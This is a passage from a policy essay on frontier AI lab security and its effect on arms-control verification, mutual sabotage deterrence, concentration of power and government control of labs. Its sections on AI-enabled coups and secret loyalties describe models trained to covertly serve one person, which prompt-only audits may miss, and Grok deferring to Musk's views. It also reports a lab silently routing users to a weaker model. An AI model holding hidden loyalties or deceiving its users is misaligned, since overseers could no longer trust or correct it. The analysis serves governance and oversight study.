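Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted such inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics.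 Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because the inspections they demand would be dangerous for the other side.

### The trade-off in a data centre

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look at and what other secrets are kept nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production happens slowly in a few large plants, while weapons work is small-scale and quick, and a state can pass it off as conventional explosives testing at any of its many military bases. Verifying a ban on weapons work would therefore require far more intrusive inspections.

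Satellites can see a large AI data centre's building and power lines, so from outside it is like the production plant. What happens inside is harder to verify, like the weapons work, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model, and an operator can switch between them quickly. A limit on how many data centres a country builds could therefore be verified with little access, but a limit on what it trains there would require checks on code, data and weights, which are the lab's most valuable secrets. These checks could give away more than a warhead inspection, which reveals a design at most, because an inspector who copies the weights has the model itself.

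### What better security hides

Without inspections, a country has to rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor a rival's AI projects, and stronger lab security makes that harder. Suppose those agencies could detect 40% of banned training runs, and a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If stronger security cuts the detection rate to 20%, the agreement fails unless inspectors make up the difference.

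A spy who only wants to know what a lab is training often needs the same access as one who wants to steal the trained model. The isolated networks, shielded rooms and staff vetting in the draft SL5 standard would keep out both. Dividing work into compartments also reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, whether that secret is an honest lab's ideas or a banned training run.

Countries can limit this loss by agreeing what to leave visible. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Governments could leave data centres' cooling and power equipment in plain sight and announce large training runs, while still guarding the weights. A rival could then see roughly how much computing was going on, though not what it was for, and a thief would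 gain very little.

### Why a treaty needs secure labs

A limit on training does little if a country can steal the models it has promised not to train. Suppose the United States and China agree to train no models above a certain level, and an American lab already has a model above it. If a Chinese agency stole that model, it wouldn't need a large training run, so inspectors watching for one would see nothing unusual. The agency could also run the model on far fewer chips than the thousands that most verification proposals are designed to detect. Countries outside the agreement could steal the model too. The American government would have less reason to sign if it expected such thefts.

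Security also affects how much access a country can safely allow. In the worked example, if better protection let inspections detect 90% of cheating without revealing too much, a deal would be possible even in the case that requires 88% detection. A badly defended lab is in a position similar to Britain's between the wars. It has an extra reason to refuse inspectors, because they might learn how to get back in without permission.

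In this model, stronger security makes agreements harder to verify if they rely on spying and easier to verify if they rely on inspection. The net effect depends on whether inspection of AI can work.

### Six layers of verification

The most detailed account of how it might work is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

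1. The work a country declares really happened as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no hidden data centres.

A party that wants to cheat will choose the method that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, the system as a whole would catch only about 30% of cheats.

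Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The table adds a rough judgement of how lab security would affect each layer.

| Layer | How it works | Does it need secure facilities? | Effect of stronger lab security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they have run | Yes, to stop tampering with the chips | Mostly helpful |
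| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Yes, to protect the taps and the samples | Mixed, since encrypted data is useless without the key |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and rerun parts of it | Yes, because rerunning work needs the lab's code, data and weights | Mostly helpful |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | No | Harmful if compartments keep staff from noticing violations |
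| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No | Harmful for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Very harmful |

The layer built into chips depends on hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what it has run. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts only with approved system software. That software records the chip's work and signs the record with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. A signed certificate could show that a certain model came from certain code and data, without revealing the model, code or data to the inspector.

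Existing chips are probably not secure enough for this. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of some of the relevant technology. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip is made, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips in the other country that its own companies may have designed.

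Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, but the data they collect has to be analysed somewhere safe. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, while the host controls the building around them, supervises the operators and checks what leaves. The cluster can take in the lab's secrets and release only a small result, such as whether the work followed the rules. This is close to the SL5 draft's weight enclave, so a lab that had built an enclave would already know much of what it needs to host a trusted cluster. The sensors and taps could be spying devices, so both sides would have to agree on simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices.

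The verification layers that depend on people are closest to ready, but they are also the ones that compartmentalization weakens. They work best when a violation needs many accomplices. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, but a similar project may need far fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Secure labs could help the technical layers, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade those layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

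Hidden data centres are the hardest case for verification. Attestation can't cover undeclared chips unless they are designed not to work without a licence. Inspectors could also track chips from the factory onwards, although millions are already in use. Otherwise, inspectors depend mostly on informants and spies, and good security at a hidden data centre can make it harder for them to get information out.

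### How nuclear inspectors handled the problem

Nuclear arms control faces a similar difficulty. Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can track by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. To verify that a country is dismantling stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works.

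The traditional solution is an information barrier. A device measures the radiation from a warhead, analyses it internally and displays only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. The extra equipment that hides the measurements makes both assurances harder to get.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, propose verifying warheads without ever recording the secret information. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last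 pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bag holds 60 marbles and each bucket already held 7,310, he counts 7,370 in both and learns almost nothing about the bags. If Alice had doctored one pair to hide a difference, there would be a one in ten chance that Bob left that pair until last. After three rounds, her chance of going undetected would be one in a thousand.

For warheads, neutron detectors that start with matching random counts take the place of the buckets. An inspector compares the counts after neutrons have passed through the warhead and through a reference warhead. Each set of counts looks random, but the difference between them shows whether the objects match. In computer simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The group's 2014 paper in Nature, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, presents this as a way to avoid information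 barriers, which are vulnerable to tampering and snooping.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories were less convinced. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they point out that the method shows only that objects are alike. Unless the inspector knows that the reference object is a real warhead, it could be an empty container that every other object matches. A failed match could also reveal part of the secret, and slight misalignments could leak it gradually over many tests.

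Comparing AI models is easier in one respect, because copies of a file are identical and a short digital fingerprint can confirm it. But a lab could still prove that all its declared computers run a harmless model while training a forbidden one somewhere else. An AI treaty would usually also need to establish what a model can do or how the lab trained it, and matching copies can't show that.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

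Some strategists think that rivals could restrain each other without inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A country that alone had AI far beyond human ability could dominate all others.
2. Its rivals would regard an attempt to build one as a threat to their survival.
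3. They would sabotage the project, first covertly or by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centres.
4. Each country expects this, so none makes the attempt.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime of deterrence by sabotage can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and is sufficiently able to sabotage them. Security strong enough to keep out states would reduce both. Hendrycks and colleagues think security against a superpower is implausible anyway, and they argue against fortifying data centres. Commenting on an article critical of their proposal, a defender wrote that states should work to preserve "the mutual vulnerability of AI projects", even as projects become harder to spy on or steal from. The defender added that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

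People who hold this view can still want labs to keep out terrorists and criminals. But if they are right, moving from SL4 to SL5 does harm.

Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival succeeded. A cyberattack has a 60% chance of stopping the rival and an expected loss of 5 from retaliation, while a missile strike has a 90% chance and an expected loss of 40. A cyberattack is then worthwhile if the country sees more than about an 8% chance that the rival would otherwise succeed, and it is always better than a missile strike. Now suppose that better security cuts the cyberattack's chance of working to 10%. If the rival's chance of success is below 44%, no attack is worthwhile and the project can go ahead. Above 44%, a missile strike is the best option. The numbers are invented, but *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that if projects resisted cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence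 would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Security that stops theft may not stop all sabotage, because a data centre still needs electricity, cooling and replacement parts from outside. A rival might still be able to attack a data centre but no longer know what it was attacking, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

Critics doubt that this kind of deterrence would work even with today's security. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, and that a country could rebuild or move a damaged project. Sabotage also risks war, and they note that the US government said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also objects that the red lines are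 unclear and that rivals couldn't monitor them.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. Spying on a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from stealing its ideas, so even espionage meant to keep the peace could raise tensions.

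Defenders reply that thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement is a clear enough red line. They expect that such research would probably take months to produce a decisive advantage, and that a rival could notice and disrupt it. This is plausible if a country starts it all at once in a huge data centre, but less convincing if labs hand over their research to AI gradually, as they seem to be doing.

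If the critics are right, security strong enough to keep out states destroys little that was working. But it could still give a rival more reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, partly because other countries might steal it. If security prevented that theft, a lead would be more decisive and a rival would have more to fear from it. Wildeford and Delaney also mention the opposite strategy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without clear red lines.

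### The US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they are far from inspecting each other's data centres. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two countries held what Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) calls their first AI dialogue. At a summit the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Such a channel could prevent some false alarms, because a government that noticed a suspicious data centre could ask about it before acting, though it would have no way to check the answer.

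Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders remained far apart on wider rules (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

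By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a promise about military decisions is among the hardest to verify. The AI involved may run on a few chips at any of hundreds of bases, and inspectors would have to examine command systems that no army would show to a rival. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to verify because those runs happen at relatively few sites, many of which belong to companies.

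The order in which security and verification develop therefore matters. If labs reach state-proof security on the SL5 Task Force's timetable while the two governments still have only a dialogue and a channel, each government will lose much of its ability to observe the other's projects, with nothing to replace it. Trusted clusters and tamper-resistant hardware take years to prepare, so governments that want the option of a treaty would need to develop them while labs strengthen their security.

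## Does security concentrate power in a few hands?

Security that keeps a rival's spies out of a lab also leaves the people who control the lab with something nobody else has. Some critics worry less about races and treaties than about what those people might do with it. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Very capable AI will give whoever controls it economic, political and military power.
2. Powerful people behave better when others can compete with them, resist them or refuse to help them.
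3. If nobody can steal, leak or match the AI, its controllers face less competition and resistance. They also need less help, because the AI can do much of the work.
4. Strong security therefore removes a check on them.

Security only prevents theft and leaks, so rivals can still develop similar models themselves. As long as they can match a released model within three to eight months, a secure lab's advantage doesn't last long. The argument that security concentrates power is much stronger if a lab could do something irreversible in those months, or if its AI sped up research so much that rivals kept falling further behind.

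### Firms, insiders and countries

Critics have at least three different fears. One is that a few firms will dominate the market for AI. Securing the weights probably contributes little to this, because a company would have trouble openly selling a stolen model. Protecting ideas and blocking distillation matter more, because smaller developers catch up by using leading labs' ideas and distilling their models. Expensive security also favours large firms. If security strong enough to stop state attackers cost $1 billion a year, it would add 2% to the costs of a lab that spends $50 billion and 50% to the costs of one that spends $2 billion. A law requiring every frontier lab to have such security might leave very few of them.

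A second fear is that a small group inside a lab or government will use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this risk. Anyone who tries to take over a country illegally now needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, and fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would make their refusal matter less. A leader might replace people with AI systems openly built to obey that leader, or somebody might plant secret loyalties in systems that others trust. A few people might also get sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

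Security against theft most directly affects whether a small group has sole access to advanced AI. Restricting information within a lab could increase the danger of concentrated power, because fewer employees would know what the newest model can do or what their leaders are using it for.

The third fear is that one country will dominate the others. State-proof security at American labs would make this more likely if those labs were far ahead. Aschenbrenner and others who want an American lead would see that as a benefit, but someone in Brazil or India, who has no vote in American elections, could reasonably see it as a danger.

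### Would theft spread power?

If keeping AI secure concentrates power, then theft might spread it. Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the American atomic bomb project, acted on similar reasoning when he passed secrets to the Soviet Union. He explained decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet bomb did end that monopoly, but the power it brought went to Stalin's government.

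The thieves most able to steal and use a frontier lab's technology are themselves powerful states. If China's government stole an American model, it would be better able to resist the United States, but it could also use the model to tighten control over its own citizens. The theft would do little to restrain an American chief executive planning a coup. Smaller countries might gain by playing the two powers off against each other, but people living under either government might gain nothing.

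Other thieves would be worse at checking anyone's power. A criminal gang could use a stolen model for extortion, but that wouldn't make a lab or government more accountable. A competing company might make the market less concentrated, but it gains little from stealing a model it can already distil. Publishing the weights would make them available to everyone, including terrorists, and the companies and states with the most chips would still get the most use out of them.

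Leaks about a lab's conduct are much more useful for checking concentrated power than leaks of model weights. An employee who reveals that a chief executive has ordered a secret change to a model gives the board, the courts and the press something to act on without releasing the model. Someone who fears concentrated power should therefore want labs to secure their weights without preventing employees from revealing misconduct.

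A leading lab could also share its models deliberately, which would let somebody choose who receives them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. "Effective" computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If it grows twelvefold a year, threefold from methods and fourfold from larger training runs, the buyers would be at most about 11 months behind. They would also have to protect the weights they bought, so sharing weights needs good security at more developers.

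### Which measures bind the leadership?

Security also protects a lab from the people who work there. An insider could misuse a model without stealing it, particularly since labs keep versions for testing that don't refuse dangerous requests. An insider could also give a model a secret loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne describe sophisticated secret loyalties, which would lead a model to look for ways to help its secret master in all sorts of situations. Unlike backdoors, these loyalties would need no trigger. They think current models lack the awareness and independence for this, but may soon have both. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that people can already train early versions into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only send prompts may miss them.

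The paper also mentions a publicly available frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches the behaviour of xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said the model identified itself as an xAI product and tried to align its answers with the company's views. If so, nobody planted the loyalty. It also wasn't very secret, because users could see the searches, but the same behaviour would have been much harder to catch if the searches had been hidden.

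Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the model's standing instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions and stop employees from changing them without review. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented this. xAI didn't name the person responsible, so the public couldn't tell whether a junior employee or someone senior had made the change.

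Seniority matters because many controls that stop an ordinary employee don't stop a leader. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as motives for insiders, and describe insiders as limited by their own access and expertise. A chief executive may have a different motive, such as ambition, and can order other people to provide any missing access or expertise. The table below gives rough judgements of whom each kind of measure restrains.

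| Measure | Outsiders | Ordinary staff | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks, guards and limits on outgoing data | Yes | Partly | No, since leaders can use the model inside |
| Staff vetting | Yes, against planted spies | Yes | Rarely, since leaders usually run it |
| Compartments | Yes | Yes | No, and they can help leaders hide things |
| Approval by several people | Partly | Yes | Only if leaders can't choose or dismiss the approvers |
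| Logs that nobody can secretly alter | They help to detect a break-in | Yes | Only if someone independent reads them |
| Audits of training data and models | Yes, against poisoning | Yes | Only if the auditors don't answer to the leaders |
| Refusals built into every copy of a model | Until a thief removes them | Yes | Only if leaders can't order an exception |

The independence of approvers makes a large difference. Suppose any change to a model's training needs three approvals, and each potential approver has a 10% chance of going along with an improper request. If the three are fixed in advance and decide independently, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three agree. If a leader can pick any three from a staff of 30, the chance of finding three willing people is about 59%. Asking around would be risky, since anyone who refused could become a whistleblower, but loyal subordinates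 are often easy to identify without asking.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends strong information security to prevent secret loyalties and unauthorised use of models without safeguards. It also recommends that labs tell outsiders what their models can do and give several independent groups access to the most powerful abilities. These recommendations are compatible because a lab can control who alters a model while letting many people use it. A lab that adopted only the first three measures in the table would be well protected against spies but would have done almost nothing to restrain its leaders.

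Banerjee and Aarne consider defences against tampering seriously underdeveloped, and doubt that companies will pay for enough work on them without government help. Companies have even less reason to pay for controls on their own executives, because those executives approve the budget.

### One project or several?

Building powerful AI in one place might be the best way to protect it. Some proposals would merge the leading Western labs into a single project to develop AGI. If stronger security makes such a merger more likely, the merger could concentrate power far more than any individual security measure does.

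Hadshar and Davidson think that a single AI project would be better protected than several if nothing else changed. It would have fewer systems that could fail, more money than any one company and access to the government's best defences. But a merged project would be a more attractive target, so rivals might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also grow much larger than the labs it replaced. If three labs of 2,000 people became an organisation of 10,000, spies would have more people to recruit and more buildings to get into. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

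They conclude that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but would also make rivals want them more, and they can't say which effect would be larger. China could respond by devoting more resources to theft, while criminals and weaker states mostly couldn't. A merger is therefore more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading to many groups than to stop China from getting one. The effect on racing is also unclear, because combining American computing power might lengthen the American lead, but China might combine its own.

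Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival labs have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and competition pushes them to sell their best models to the public. A single project would face neither pressure, and would probably work more closely with the government. Rules could require it to sell access or limit what it may do, but its leaders might ignore those rules once they had enormous power. For this reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a merger, though they call its overall effect very unclear.

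They say how they could be wrong. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% might accept much more concentrated power in return for a small improvement in safety. They also acknowledge that perhaps only a single project could achieve good enough security.

Critics of their analysis reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. If each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen, there is a 27% chance that at least one model is stolen. To bring that down to 10%, each lab would have to cut its own risk to about 3.5%. This is a good reason to doubt that several labs could keep a dangerous model from spreading. The argument is weaker if some labs' models are much less capable than others, because losing the third-best model matters less than losing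 the best.

Having several projects helps protect against secret loyalties. If each of the three labs independently has a 10% chance of having a compromised model, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand, and a government could use models from different labs to check each other's work. With a single project, there would be no independent model to compare. Someone who fears a hidden takeover more than theft therefore has a reason to prefer several projects, even though the risk of theft favours having one.

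Lab security doesn't have to lead to a merger, though. Hadshar and Davidson list research into better security, along with safeguards against secret loyalties, among the things worth doing whether there is one project or several. Their endorsement doesn't necessarily extend to every view of AI risk. But they treat concentrated power as one of the main dangers of AI, so their support is fairly strong evidence that people who share this fear need not oppose security.

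### The restricted models of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of a company deciding who may use its most capable AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting past cyber defences, according to Fortune (2026). A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026), says access began with just over 40 American technology, finance and security companies. It grew to nearly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries within about two months.

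On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough, according to *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026). The US government then blocked Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. On June 26 it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). OpenAI gave one of its new models a limited release the same day.

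These events prompted complaints about all three kinds of concentrated power, though least about insiders. Huxiu's commentary objects that British financial institutions needed approval from both Anthropic and the American government through an opaque process. It calls this a new form of American dominance and urges China to rely on its own AI. The commentary is openly nationalist, but British complaints were similar. In July a government-appointed adviser, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank, said that the few banks in Britain with access were mainly branches of American ones. Large British banks had no clear date for getting access, according to CFi.CN's *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026). Rees wanted Britain to develop its own models. Anthropic replied that it was gradually widening access outside the United States.

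The complaint about the market has better support. Anthropic routed risky requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user, but when it suspected distillation it made the switch without notice. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that researchers saw this as an attempt to hamper open-source AI and mislead users. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called concentrating such capabilities "net negative for humanity".

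*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a June 2026 letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, sensibly distinguishes restrictions on hacking and biological weapons, which it accepts, from limits on using Fable 5 to build competing language models, which it opposes. Anthropic has good reason to make copying harder, since other developers have run large campaigns to distil Claude. But the limits also protect Anthropic from competition, and researchers who don't know they are getting worse answers can't complain about them.

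By November the gap between the restricted and public versions was fairly narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but lacks some of its safeguards. On one test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. The restricted abilities are mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic says misuse could lead to cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access.

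So far, these restrictions have withheld particular abilities for limited periods, and most customers have had nearly the same model as the few with full access. A lab that kept a much stronger model to itself would have far more power, and the public might not know the model existed.

Anthropic chose this list of customers, and could have sold Mythos to ten organisations or ten thousand while protecting the weights equally well. But the protection made its choice effective, because a bank that was refused access couldn't download a leaked copy. Without making the weights easier to steal, Anthropic and the American government could make this power over access less arbitrary by publishing the criteria and letting someone independent hear appeals.

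## Does strong security bring the state into the labs?

The American government already influenced which customers could use Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. It may gain more influence if labs try to keep out a leading state's spies, because they probably can't do so without help from their own government, and such help tends to come with conditions.

### What a company can't do for itself

A company sees only the attacks that reach its own staff and systems. The National Security Agency can intercept foreign communications, so it may learn about an operation while the spies are still planning it. Government investigators can also vet people more thoroughly. They can search intelligence records, interview an applicant's neighbours and use lie detectors, which American law bars most private employers from using. A lab can dismiss an employee it suspects of spying, but only the authorities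 can tap the employee's phone or make an arrest.

In "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash security programme, China could probably still steal a lab's weights if it made the theft its top priority. According to Situational Awareness, reducing the chance to below 10% would more or less require a government project. One anonymous estimate from 2024 is weak evidence, but the draft SL5 standard also leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough. Governments don't reliably protect sensitive data either, as the theft of millions of American security clearance files showed.

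The labs have responded partly by hiring people who used to do security work for the state. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into this hiring. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there.

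These hires bring experience and contacts, but a former FBI agent can no longer get a warrant. They also work for the companies, so hiring them isn't evidence that the government directs the labs. If anything, having them on staff may let the labs put off asking for official help.

### From advice to direction

A lab could become dependent on the government gradually.

| Step | What the lab gets | What the government gains |
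|---|---|---|
| Advice | Warnings, and tests of its defences | Knowledge of the lab's weaknesses |
| Clearances | Better-vetted staff and access to secret warnings | Power over who can do certain jobs |
| Conditions | Continued help | A say in hiring, investors and publication |
| Classified work | Contracts and protected buildings | Models suited to its needs, and staff who can't discuss them |
| Direction | Perhaps guards, electricity and money | Control over what the lab builds and for whom |

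A lab that receives only advice from the government can ignore an unwelcome demand. But if its researchers need clearances to enter their building, the government can stop their work by withdrawing the clearances.

The later steps aren't inevitable. Going from advice to direction takes four moves. If each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, about 6% of labs that accept advice end up under direction. If each has an 80% chance, about 41% do. Rules that make any one move harder therefore reduce the risk that a lab ends up under direction.

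Anthropic went through several of these steps, according to the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

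On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to make it supply Claude without them.

### The case for a government project

Aschenbrenner would welcome state involvement. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He doesn't expect the army to employ the researchers, but he thinks it's possible. He thinks the labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

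He argues that security alone requires such a project, but he also makes a constitutional argument. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in the world, he would rather have it controlled by a government than by a chief executive. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". A government could also make all the labs slow down together for safety, since competition makes it difficult for any one of them to slow down alone.

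This is a serious answer to the fear that a lab's leaders will seize power, but those checks depend on people whom AI could replace. A president who controlled both the army and the best AI would also be more dangerous than a chief executive who controlled only the AI. Nor do the checks protect people outside the United States. Merging the labs adds the risks of having one project instead of several.

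*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also warns about security, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. It notes that a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

Supporting legally required security doesn't commit someone to supporting a government project. In April 2024, then-Senator Mitt Romney and three other US senators proposed a framework that would require frontier developers to meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft and leaks. A federal body would oversee the developers, but the companies would still own and run the models. This would address the commercial problem that no lab wants to slow down alone. It wouldn't give the companies any of the state's intelligence or police powers, so it would probably do more to get every lab to SL3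 or SL4 than to get any of them to SL5.

### The case against

Critics worry about what happens once officials treat AI mainly as a matter of national security. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival to justify measures that people would not normally accept. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account resembles the most dangerous narratives in earlier research on why great powers fail to deal with threats to humanity, in which concern about national security displaces concern about the shared danger. It also argues that he doesn't properly consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

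Framing AI development as a matter of national defence could be self-fulfilling. The Chinese government can at least hope that an American company selling chatbots is aiming for profit. But if the US government moved leading researchers into a guarded site and described their work as a defence project, China would have good reason to respond with its own.

Officials could also classify the work. Outside researchers might then be unable to learn about a safety problem, and an employee who revealed one could go to prison. But the two governments might find it easier to negotiate treaty limits if each controlled its own labs.

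A government doesn't have to treat everything about AI as a security matter. It could protect weights and restrict dangerous hacking abilities, for example, while leaving most research and safety results open. But officials can stretch the word "security" to cover disputes that aren't about security.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic didn't give way. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

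In August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum suggesting that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then said instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

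The government didn't act as if it feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos. This behaviour is compatible with worrying about dependence on a supplier that sets conditions, but hardly with believing that the supplier would sabotage its own software.

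A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority found ample support for the designation in the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also rejected the speech claim, because they thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and not over Anthropic's support for regulation.

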